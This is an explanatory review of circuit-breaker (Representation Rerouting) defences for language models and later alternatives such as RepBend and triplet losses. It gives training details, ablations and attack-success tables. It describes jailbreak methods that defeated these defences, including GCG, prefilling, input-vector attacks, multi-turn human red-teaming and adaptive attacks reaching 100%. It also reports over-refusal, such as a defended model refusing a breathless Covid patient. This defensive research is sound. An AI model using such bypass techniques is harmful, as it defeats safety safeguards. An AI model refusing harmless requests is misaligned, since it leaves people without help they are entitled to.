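For both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the researchers measured the harmful-text loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20. Each batch had 16 examples, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

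Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that RR is close to a much older kind of training. A contrastive loss takes pairs of examples, pulls together those that belong together, and pushes the others apart until they reach a set distance, the margin. If distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity and the margin is 1, the penalty for a pair that should be apart is

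max(0, 1 − (1 − cos(h, h′))) = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

which is exactly the RR loss. Each pair consists of the frozen model's activation and the trained model's activation for the same text.

The RR loss compares each text's activations only with the original model's activations for the same text, so it never compares harmful text with harmless text. A harmful activation can therefore land next to those of harmless conversations without raising the loss, provided it is orthogonal to its own original. The loss also has no term that draws harmful activations together. Simko and colleagues consider such grouping useful for getting a uniform reply, such as a refusal.

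### Harmful answers without their requests

To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues used examples and a wide range of harm categories to prompt an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers. They then removed any generated example that was worded too similarly to a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. The filter compares word sequences using BLEU, a machine translation score, with a cut-off of 0.3, so it keeps the test requests out of the training data but can leave in other requests on the same topics.

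Models that already refuse well need additional training examples. When Llama 3 reads a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put it into the internal state that precedes a refusal. Training on that state would disrupt the refusal mechanism and might not change the state that a jailbreak produces. The researchers therefore added examples containing only the harmful answer. Without a request to trigger a refusal, the model is closer to its situation after a successful jailbreak. Simko and colleagues also consider activations from plain harmful requests a poor guide to dangerous behaviour.

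When an example includes the request, RR applies the harmful-text loss to the tokens of both the request and the answer. Zou and colleagues report that this improves robustness. It also complicates their account of the method, because some of the protection may come from how the model processes a harmful request rather than from anything that happens while it generates the answer.

The retain set has to mark out what should not change, and ordinary conversation is only part of this. Zou and colleagues used three kinds of text:

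- UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, represents everyday use.
- XSTest contains prompts that models tend to refuse for no good reason, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Without borderline cases like these, training could learn to disrupt any text that contains a violent word.
- For Llama 3, they added harmful requests followed by refusals. These train the model to keep its polite refusals, which are more useful than gibberish to someone who simply asks for something harmful.

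The same algorithm can be applied to other systems by changing the training data. For a model that also takes images as input, the researchers had one model describe photographs and another write harmful questions and answers based on the descriptions. They computed the loss on every token after the image. For agents, which act by calling functions (to send an email, for example), they generated harmful requests from a list of function definitions and used GPT-3.5 to produce the corresponding calls.

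### Removing or replacing one part at a time

The following results come from ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and leave the rest unchanged. Zou and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over plain requests and five attacks. For comparison, the original Llama 3 8B scored 8.05 on MT-Bench and the original Mistral 7B scored 7.60.

| Model | Version | Average ASR | MT-Bench |
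|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full RR | 2.5% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Without the answers that lack a request | 5.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Without refusals in the retain set | 0.6% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | New random positive target at each step | 9.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | New random target centred on zero | did not converge | – |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU loss | did not converge | – |
| Mistral 7B | Full RR | 7.0% | 7.5 |
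| Mistral 7B | New random positive target at each step | 6.1% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | RMU loss | 2.8% | 7.1 |

Adding answers without requests more than halved the attack success rate on Llama 3 and lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.1 points. Removing the refusals from the retain set made the model even harder to attack, so a developer who looked only at attack success rates would have preferred this version. But it also lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.3 points, and since MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, the damage was not limited to refusals.

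The two random variants differ from RMU in that they draw a new target at every step and compare directions only, scaling both the activation and the target to length 1. One worked and the other failed, and a little algebra offers a reason. If u is the scaled activation and r the target, their squared distance is

‖u − r‖² = 2 − 2(u·r).

When r is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, u·r averages zero. The expected squared distance is then 2 for every u, so training doesn't favour any direction for u. When every coordinate of r is positive, the targets cluster around the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The variant that worked was therefore close to training with a fixed target, even though it drew a new vector each time.

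This makes it less likely that the RMU loss failed on Llama 3 because it used a common target. The target's length is a more likely cause. Zou and colleagues mention that this length needs extensive tuning, and Dang and colleagues found that a fixed length that worked in the early layers of Zephyr-7B was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. RR had to work at both layer 10 and layer 20. Adaptive RMU, which addresses this problem, came later and was not part of the comparison.

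On Mistral 7B, the RMU loss did converge. The resulting model resisted attacks better than the RR model but lost more on MT-Bench, while training with random positive targets gave almost the same results as RR on both measures. The evidence for the cosine loss therefore comes mainly from Llama 3, where it led to a much lower attack success rate than random positive targets at the same MT-Bench score. Zou and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences in the table may be noise.

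Another experiment bears on the premise that harmful answers pass through a limited set of internal states. The researchers divided the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Under attack, the Llama 3 model trained only on cybercrime complied with 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of misinformation requests. The model trained only on chemical and biological weapons complied with 1.6% of requests in that category and 73.3% of misinformation requests.

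These results are evidence against a single "harmful" state that any sample of harmful text would reveal. Training on broad categories generalised better. The model trained on a general category of harmful content complied with 15.8% of misinformation requests and 20.6% of requests about chemical and biological weapons. Mistral 7B generalised better than Llama 3. Its highest compliance rate was 41.4%, when it was trained on chemical and biological weapons and tested on illegal activities. RR needs examples of most kinds of harm, though it may not need examples of every attack.

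### Inside Llama 3 8B

Zou and colleagues also examined how the activations change when the defence takes effect. They gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer, "Here is how to" followed by a dangerous task and the words "1. Start with", and let the model continue. They then ran the same text through the original model and compared the activations of the two models at layers 5, 10 and 20.

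At layer 5, the two models' activations stayed similar. At layers 10 and 20, their cosine similarity fell sharply partway through the supplied opening, before either model had generated any text. The comparison is most reliable over this opening because both models were given the same text. The text they generated afterwards differed, which accounts for some of the later difference in activations.

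When the model continued from the opening, it produced fragments such as stray full stops and a repeated "I". Mistral 7B, given a similar opening, repeated pieces of words. This incoherence is unsurprising, because the RR loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues suggested steering the activations towards a refusal direction, or towards the token that ends a text, but left both ideas to future work.

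The early reaction also means that the trained change responds to harmful text the model reads as well as text it writes, because a transformer processes both in the same way. This helps against prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, but it could cause problems for a moderator who asks the model to classify a harmful passage.

In other cases the output breaks down later. When the researchers spelled the name of a drug with hyphens between the letters, Mistral 7B produced plausible technical text at first, then began to repeat itself. They report that output under attack often becomes meaningless like this before it reveals anything harmful. Whether that happens in time depends on how early the dangerous information appears in the answer.

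The norms also often rose dramatically once the defence took effect, particularly at layer 20, although the loss on harmful text has no term for them. The residual stream may explain why. A layer can make an activation nearly orthogonal to the original by adding a large vector at a right angle to it, without removing the original. For example, adding (12, −9) to (3, 4) gives (15, −5), which is about three times as long as (3, 4) and has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

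In the example with the hyphenated drug name, the cosine similarity fell only slightly while the norms in the later layers rose sharply, yet the output still broke down. The larger norms may therefore cause some of the disruption that the method was designed to cause by changing the direction of the representations. This evidence comes from a few prompts on two models, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often each pattern occurs. The changes are large enough that a separate probe could detect them and replace the nonsense with a clear message.

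In an independent replication, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*) applied circuit breakers to four models, following the published procedure, and had a language model rate the fluency of their replies to harmful requests. Fluency fell close to zero on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not on Llama 3.1 8B.

Assogba and colleagues treat this as a severe loss of usefulness. Whether it is one depends partly on how usefulness is defined, since RR is supposed to break answers to harmful requests. But these requests contained no jailbreak, and a refusal-trained model would normally refuse most of them fluently. The low scores suggest that gibberish had replaced many of those refusals, which including refusals in the retain set should prevent. The original recipe was developed on Llama 3 and Mistral and may need adjusting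 for other model families.

### RR and RMU compared

Zou and colleagues present circuit breaking as a family of methods that extends RMU. RR and RMU both keep a frozen copy of the model. Both disrupt activations on one set of texts and use a distance penalty to preserve them on another. Neither specifies a replacement answer or uses a direction for a concept such as harm. They differ in the target and the texts. The table compares them using Dang and colleagues' settings for RMU and Zou and colleagues' settings for RR.

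| | RMU | RR |
|---|---|---|
| Text to disrupt | Documents on a hazardous subject | Harmful answers, with or without the request |
| Target | One vector, cu, for every token | Any direction at least a right angle away from the token's own original activation |
| Length of the new activation | Set by c | Free |
| Where the loss applies | One layer | Layers 10 and 20 |
| What training changes | The weights of three layers | Low-rank adapters in layers 0 to 20 |
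| Weight of the retain term | Constant | Rises from 0 to α/2 |

In the two-dimensional example, suppose RMU's target is (6, 0). Forget-set tokens at (3, 4) and (4, −3) must then both move to (6, 0). Under RR, they can swap positions instead. Both then have a loss of zero and are as far apart as before.

The explanation for RMU's success, that forget texts become indistinguishable to the later layers, therefore doesn't apply to RR. RR's loss can reach zero while the activations still differ systematically from text to text. RR instead changes how those activations relate to the layers that process them. Layers 21 to 31 of Llama 3 8B have no adapters, so they still process their input as they did before RR. An activation that has rotated by 90 degrees and perhaps tripled in length is unlike anything they were trained to process, so they turn it into nonsense.

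## How well did circuit breakers withstand jailbreaks?

Circuit breakers held up well against single-message attacks in their original evaluation, but much less well against attackers who could hold a conversation or adapt to the defence. RR cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B to 3.8%. Within months, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported that people using a chat window had jailbroken the same model on 51.7% of harmful requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached 100% with an automated attack.

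### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested each model on harmful requests from HarmBench, both without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. They used HarmBench's classifier to label whether each response complied, and checked the labels by hand.

The attacks require different kinds of access. Hand-written jailbreaks, translation into other languages and three automated ways of writing prompts (AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR) require only the ability to send the model text. GCG, the gradient-based search for adversarial suffixes, also produces a text prompt, but the search requires the model's weights. Prefilling requires control over the first words of the answer, which some companies have offered customers. The last two attacks change the model's input vectors or its activations, so only someone running the model can use them.

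The table gives the ASR in each condition. The comparison models are the original Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B adversarially trained against GCG. The last column shows Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods.

| Condition | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
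| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
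| Input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

RR lowered the average by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, and the MT-Bench scores barely changed. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3. Scores fell more on one of the six, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both models lost about two points on it.

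R2D2 illustrates the weakness of training against one attack. It resisted GCG better than RR did, but TAP-T succeeded on 68.7% of requests. Its much lower MT-Bench score may be partly due to its chat training, which was simpler than the standard Mistral model's.

RR's training data did not include the attacks, which Zou and colleagues call unseen, but they chose RR's settings by testing candidates against ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Their prefilling attack was also mild, because it used the same kind of generic opening for every request. They note that openings written for a particular request can work better.

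### An attacker does not pick at random

The average ASR is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the ten conditions at random, but a real attacker would use the most effective attack available to them. Against Mistral with RR, an attacker who could only enter text would choose PAIR, which succeeded on 23.3% of requests, more than twice the average. Against Llama 3 with RR, PAIR succeeded on 7.5%, about twice the average.

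The average also combines attackers with very different levels of access to the model. Four attacks (GCG, prefilling and the two that change the model's vectors) account for about four-fifths of the original Llama 3's average. Its rate was below 20% in every other condition, and two of the jailbreak methods succeeded less often than plain requests. RR lowered the average for plain requests and the five attacks that need only a text box from 13.3% to 2.4%. This is still a large reduction, but the original model already resisted most of these attacks, so there was less room to improve.

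Attackers can also try several methods in turn, which raises their overall success rate if some methods work on requests where others fail. When Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks against Llama 3 with RR, no single attack succeeded on more than 5.4% of requests, but 8.3% of requests were vulnerable to at least one.

Averaging over requests can also hide a weak spot. RR trained on one category of harm can fail badly on another, so an attacker may have more success with a subject the training data covered poorly.

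### Reading instead of rerouting

Probes can provide some of RR's protection without changing the model's activations. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same harmful and harmless texts. If a probe classified any token of the answer as harmful, the system stopped and displayed a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probe and RR refused about the same share of ordinary requests.

Across five of the ten conditions, a probe made from a small neural network lowered the average ASR on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while RR lowered it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the probe lowered the average from 80.6% to 14.3%, and RR lowered it to 11.2%. A linear probe did a little worse than the neural network probe, at 9.0% on Llama 3 and 19.0% on Mistral.

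The probes had an easier test because the attacks were not designed to evade them. Still, the probes' results suggest that much of the benefit comes from checking every token of the answer, which both methods do, and that rerouting adds a smaller benefit.

### Cygnet

Cygnet had an ASR of zero in nine conditions and 7.9% when the attacker could change the model's input vectors. It also averaged 71.9 on the six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.8 for the original Llama 3. RR alone slightly lowered those scores, so something else in Cygnet's training must have raised them.

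The paper describes Cygnet only as a combination of circuit breakers and other forms of representation control, and gives no training data, loss or settings for the other forms. Gray Swan AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, kept the model proprietary and offered access through an API. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the attacks that need gradients or work out how much of the result was due to circuit breakers. The paper also claims that Cygnet reduces harmful output by "roughly two orders of magnitude", but the fall from 38.1% to 0.8% is only a factor of about 48.

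### Images and function calls

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images, and tested it on 133 harmful requests, each referring to an image. People labelled the responses by hand. In the harder condition, an attacker with access to the model's weights altered the image to make the model comply.

| | Original | With a safety instruction | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
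| Image model, ordinary image | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Image model, altered image | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Agent, plain request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Agent, forced function call | 82% | 78% | 14% |

A safety instruction in the prompt worked reasonably well without an attack but gave no protection under one. RR kept most of its effect under attack, although its results varied by subject. With altered images, the RR model complied with 22.9% of requests about illegal activity and none involving hate speech. RR changed the model's scores on two tests of image understanding by half a point or less.

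Zou and colleagues say that RR does not solve the long-standing problem of making image classifiers resist altered images. If an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one animal for another, neither label is harmful, so a circuit breaker has nothing to detect.

The lower half of the table covers tests on agents. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery win, and gave Llama 3 8B the functions it would need. In the forced condition, the model had to begin its reply with a function's name, which resembles prefilling. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results because HarmBench's classifier had not been trained on function calls. RR also preserved the model's ability to use functions. Its score on a standard test was 76.0, compared with 74.8 before.

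All of these requests came openly from the user. The experiment did not include prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Those instructions may call for an action that looks ordinary, such as forwarding a file.

### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted gibberish as well as ordinary refusals. RR raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Both rates were still lower than R2D2's 10.6% and the 20.6% they measured for Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time.

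In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found a much larger side effect on another test. With RR, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% on a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke mistaken refusals.

Most people's messages to a chatbot come nowhere near a dangerous subject, so WildChat rarely tests whether a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Many refusals on WildChat happen for other reasons, such as a request for a story with copyrighted characters. This helps to explain why Claude 3 Opus refused about 20% of WildChat requests but only 9% of OR-Bench prompts, while the RR model refused 9% and 38.5% respectively in the same set of runs. OR-Bench concentrates on prompts that sound dangerous, so its figure greatly overstates how often a typical user would be wrongly refused, but it is more informative about nurses, security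 engineers and others whose ordinary questions sound alarming.

In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one participant reported that the RR model refused to help a user with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to a remark that a neighbour was a drug dealer, whereas the original model responded sympathetically. These examples suggest that RR made the model more sensitive to particular words. Another participant replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the RR model also refused harmful requests that contained no such words and harmful requests in French.

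A third objected that refusing a suspiciously worded request does little damage. This is true of many OR-Bench prompts, which few people would write. But the refusals also affect how we should interpret the ASR. A model can resist more attacks because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more cautious about both, which is easy to achieve and much less valuable. None of these experiments separates the two explanations, which would require comparing RR with a version of the original model that is as cautious as RR on harmless prompts.

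The RR model also has a drawback in conversations. Several of the attackers in Li and colleagues' study reported that once the model had produced gibberish, it kept doing so whatever they asked, and they had to start again. This problem can't be detected by testing one reply at a time.

### Longer conversations

Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model answers. Most people exchange several messages with a chatbot, and Li and colleagues tested whether the protection also worked in these longer conversations.

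Experienced red teamers, people who look for failures in models before release, tried to jailbreak the model through a chat window, with no access to its internals. Up to three people could attempt each request independently, with up to 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful. On 240 HarmBench requests, the red teamers succeeded against Llama 3 with RR 51.7% of the time. A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

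Attacks succeeded less often against RR than against the other three defended models, for which the success rate ranged from 70.4% (Cygnet) to 87.9%. This reverses the order in Zou and colleagues' automated tests, where Cygnet was almost perfect and RR slightly worse. Li and colleagues warn against comparing Cygnet's automated and human results directly, because the system prompt may have differed and the red teamers' skill varied. Still, Cygnet's near-zero rate under automated attack evidently did not predict how well it would withstand human attackers.

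The experiment changed several things at once. The red teamers were human, had many turns, and could adjust the randomness of the model's replies and try repeatedly. It also had no undefended Llama 3 for comparison, so we can't tell from the 51.7% how much RR helped.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compared the RR model with the original, undefended Llama 3. Both models refused direct requests for all ten harmful objectives tested. The paper then used an automated attack with the same access as an ordinary chat user and up to ten turns, running 20 trials per objective. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of trials against the RR model, only slightly less often than against the original. RR therefore added little to the model's existing refusal training against this attack.

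The Microsoft researchers then looked for the reason in the model's activations. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless texts in RR's training data, and it was 99.9% accurate on tokens it hadn't seen. They took the final harmful answer from each of five successful jailbreak conversations and ran it through the model again, varying how much of the preceding conversation they included.

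The probe classified fewer tokens of the answer as harmful when the model had read more of the conversation. The answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text when it followed the whole conversation, and moved back towards those of the harmful examples when it followed a direct harmful request. Removing the boundaries between turns made almost no difference, which suggests that the content of the earlier text matters more than the number of messages.

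This is evidence against the premise that harmful answers produce much the same activations whatever came before them. A harmful answer at the end of an innocuous-looking conversation produces different activations from the harmful answers in RR's training examples, so the change RR trained into the model may not take effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, and five conversations are a small sample. The probe may also have learned other differences between the two training sets, such as their style.

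### Attacks designed for the defence

The attack on the model's input vectors initially succeeded on 9.6% of requests against Llama 3 and 15.7% against Mistral, both using RR. After two outside researchers adapted the attack to the defence, it succeeded on 100% of requests against both models.

Zou and colleagues describe this kind of access as unrealistically strong. The attacker feeds the model vectors that don't correspond to actual words, which is impossible through a chat window. The result matters mainly as a check on the original measurement, because it shows that the low rates reflected the attack's settings at least as much as the defence's strength.

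The 100% ASR that Nasr and colleagues reported is more worrying because their attack produced ordinary text prompts. It assumed an attacker who could query the model repeatedly, learn from the results and use a lot of computing power. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. They bypassed most of the 12 on more than 90% of attempts and confirmed the successes by hand.

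Nasr and colleagues discuss circuit breakers alongside defences that train on examples of known attacks, and conclude that such training does not generalise. That diagnosis does not quite fit RR, which trains on harmful requests and answers, not jailbreaks. More likely, some prompts lead to harmful answers through activations that the training never covered, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment suggests. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by examining the activations during Nasr and colleagues' attack.

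A defence with a 100% failure rate may still be worth having, depending on what it is for. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, and that a few days of computing time on ordinary hardware is not a serious barrier. But one participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* said that a defence would be a strong result if it forced an attacker to make four times as many runs.

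The second view is reasonable for a company that can limit queries and close suspicious accounts, because extra attempts give it more chances to notice an attack. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download and attack in private. Even for a company, RR alone probably doesn't slow a skilled attacker down much, since each success took an average of 13.9 minutes.

### How far the percentages can be compared

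An attack success rate depends on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. On one set of 400 responses, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time. The best judge, JADES, agreed 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The researchers who created JADES also created that set, but JADES did best on the second set too.

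Errors of this size matter most when few responses are harmful. If 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that finds all 20 but also flags 5.8% of the rest counts 77 successes, so a true rate of 2% appears as 7.7%. If 500 are harmful, the same judge counts 529, and 50% appears as 52.9%. Differences of a few points between two strong defences may therefore come from the judge. Zou and colleagues' manual checks reduce this risk for RR. Mu's error rates cannot be used to correct other papers' results, because they were measured on different models and attacks.

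Judges also disagree about whether an answer that covers only part of a harmful request counts as a successful jailbreak. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the RR jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Without this last filter, the success rate would have been about 58.5% instead of 51.7%. Automated attacks optimise for the judge's score, and Nasr and colleagues point out that judges are models too, so an attack can fool the judge without getting a harmful answer.

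The attacker's budget has a similar effect. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of multi-turn attacks changed substantially once the number of turns, the number of retries and the choice of judge were held fixed.

The two multi-turn results for RR have different denominators. Li and colleagues' 51.7% is the share of requests on which at least one person succeeded, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' 54.2% is the share of individual trials that succeeded. If each trial independently had a 54.2% chance of success, at least one of two trials would succeed 79% of the time, so the automated attack would look considerably stronger by Li and colleagues' measure.

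Comparing the same model with and without a defence avoids most of these problems if the requests, the budget and the judge stay the same.

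## What have later representation-level defences changed?

Newer defences resist attacks on a model's internal vectors better than RR does, and Google now uses activation probes in Gemini. But an attacker who knows how a defence works can often still get past it, and results depend heavily on how researchers run an attack and judge its success. Some newer methods change where training moves harmful activations, some train a model to behave well while its activations are disturbed, and others only read the activations.

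### RepBend: pushing without a stopping point

The RR loss on harmful text reaches zero once an activation is at a right angle to its original. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle with a distance that training makes as large as it can. Their method, RepBend, adjusts low-rank adapters to minimise

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − βS + γK,

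where α, β and γ are weights. The other quantities are:

- v_s, the change in the activations on text to be preserved, which includes harmless conversations and harmful requests followed by refusals
- v_u, the change in the activations on harmful requests followed by harmful answers
- S, the average cosine similarity between the trained model's activations on different harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows
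- K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities on preserved text have moved from the original model's.

If training moves a harmful activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the RR loss stays at 1 because the direction hasn't changed. In RepBend, ‖v_u‖ rises from 0 to 5, which lowers the loss. Moving the activation to (60, 80) would lower it further, and the loss keeps falling however far the activation moves. Simko and colleagues consider this a practical weakness because training can diverge without carefully chosen loss weights and stopping time. Yousefpour and colleagues also found RepBend sensitive to the loss weights.

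The similarity term gives harmful activations a target to move towards, which RR does not. Refusals count towards both v_s and S, so their activations stay near their original positions while S draws the activations on harmful answers towards those on refusals. This should favour a refusal over gibberish. However, when the researchers forced the model to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, it still continued with random words.

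To compare the methods on equal terms, Yousefpour and colleagues retrained RMU and RR on the same data as RepBend. They also tested the released RR models. The prompt attacks in the table are plain requests, ready-made jailbreaks and persuasive rewordings. The internal attacks are GCG, prefilling and optimised input vectors, which all require more access to the model than typing a prompt. The harmless requests are ones that sound suspicious, and the capability score is an average over eight tests.

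| Model | Method | ASR, prompt attacks | ASR, internal attacks | ASR, all eight | Harmless requests followed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | – | – | 60.6% | 92.9% | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | RMU | 11.9% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 84.4% | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B | RR, retrained | 13.9% | 28.1% | 19.2% | 92.2% | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | RR, released | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 84.1% | 58.9 |
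| Mistral 7B | RepBend | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 89.2% | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | – | – | 34.0% | 88.6% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 7.9% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 74.6% | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR, retrained | 2.9% | 18.0% | 8.6% | 86.8% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR, released | 6.6% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 69.1% | 66.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 86.7% | 65.9 |

On Mistral, RepBend did much better than RR and RMU against both groups of attacks. On Llama 3, it was no better than the retrained RR model against prompts. Its average attack success rate there was lower than RR's, but 88% of the difference comes from the attack on input vectors, which succeeded on 41.7% of requests with RR and 3.3% with RepBend. Someone using a chat window can't carry out that attack.

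RMU, which was designed for one hazardous subject at a time, transferred poorly to this task and lowered capability by about 12 points on both models.

The two RR versions of Llama 3 have similar average attack success rates, but the released model followed only 52.4% of the suspicious-sounding harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, while the retrained one followed 89.2%. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them. Some of RR's over-refusal may therefore come from its training data rather than its loss function. However, the retraining data also included WildJailbreak prompts, so the retrained model had an advantage on that test.

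### Triplets: comparing harmful with harmless

Simko and colleagues added a direct comparison between harmful and harmless activations, which RR and RepBend both lack. They used a triplet loss, which requires an activation to be closer to one reference point than to another by at least a set margin.

Let h be an activation in the frozen model, h′ the corresponding activation in the trained model, and c the average of the trained model's activations on the harmful examples in a batch. With d for distance and m for the margin, the losses are

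harmful text: max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

harmless text: max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + m).

The harmful activation has to be closer to the group than to its own original, and the harmless activation has to be closer to its original. The full loss is a weighted sum of one term for each condition and a third term like RepBend's K. The first two terms can have different margins.

Suppose c = (6, −1), the margin is 3, and a harmful activation started at (3, 4). If it has moved to (3, 3), it is 5 units from c and 1 from its original position, so the loss is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7. At (6, 0), it is 1 unit from c and 5 from its original position. Since 1 − 5 + 3 is negative, the loss is zero, and unlike in RepBend, pushing the activation further from its original position does not reduce the loss. A harmless activation that has stayed at (6, 1) is 0 units from its original position and 2 from c, so its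 loss is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Training can remove this loss by moving the harmful group away.

One version also generates harmful examples that resemble successful jailbreaks more closely than plain requests do. The researchers inserted a small network at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to alter the activations so that the model would give the harmful answer. They used the altered activations as harmful examples and retrained the network periodically as the model changed.

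Simko and colleagues compared their models with the released RR and RepBend models on Llama 3 8B. They ran REINFORCE-GCG, a newer form of the GCG suffix search, on 80 requests. They also attacked the input vectors on 41 requests, trying six settings for each and keeping the most harmful result. Two automatic judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, rated the answers.

| Defence | Suffix attack, HarmBench | Suffix attack, StrongREJECT | Input vectors, HarmBench | Input vectors, StrongREJECT |
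|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| RR | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with generated examples | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The triplet model did better than RR and RepBend in every column, but the size of its advantage depends on the judge. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier often labels an answer harmful because of its first few words, even when the rest is nonsense, which matters for defences that interrupt an answer partway through. The choice of judge also affects whether RepBend or RR does better, and whether the generated examples help against attacks on the input vectors. The samples are also small. On the suffix attack, StrongREJECT's 3.8% for RR is three requests out of 80.

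Changing the attack settings can also reverse the ranking of two defences. With one of the six settings, the input-vector attack succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against RR, as scored by StrongREJECT. With another, it succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against RR. RepBend's 3.3% in its own evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist a different version of the same attack.

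RepBend also lost more general ability in this comparison. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75% to 49%, while the RR model lost nothing and the triplet models lost about a point or less. Yousefpour and colleagues reported an average drop of only 1.2 points across eight tests that included GSM8K, but a 26-point fall on GSM8K alone would lower that average by 3.3 points. The two groups may have tested different versions of the model or scored its answers differently.

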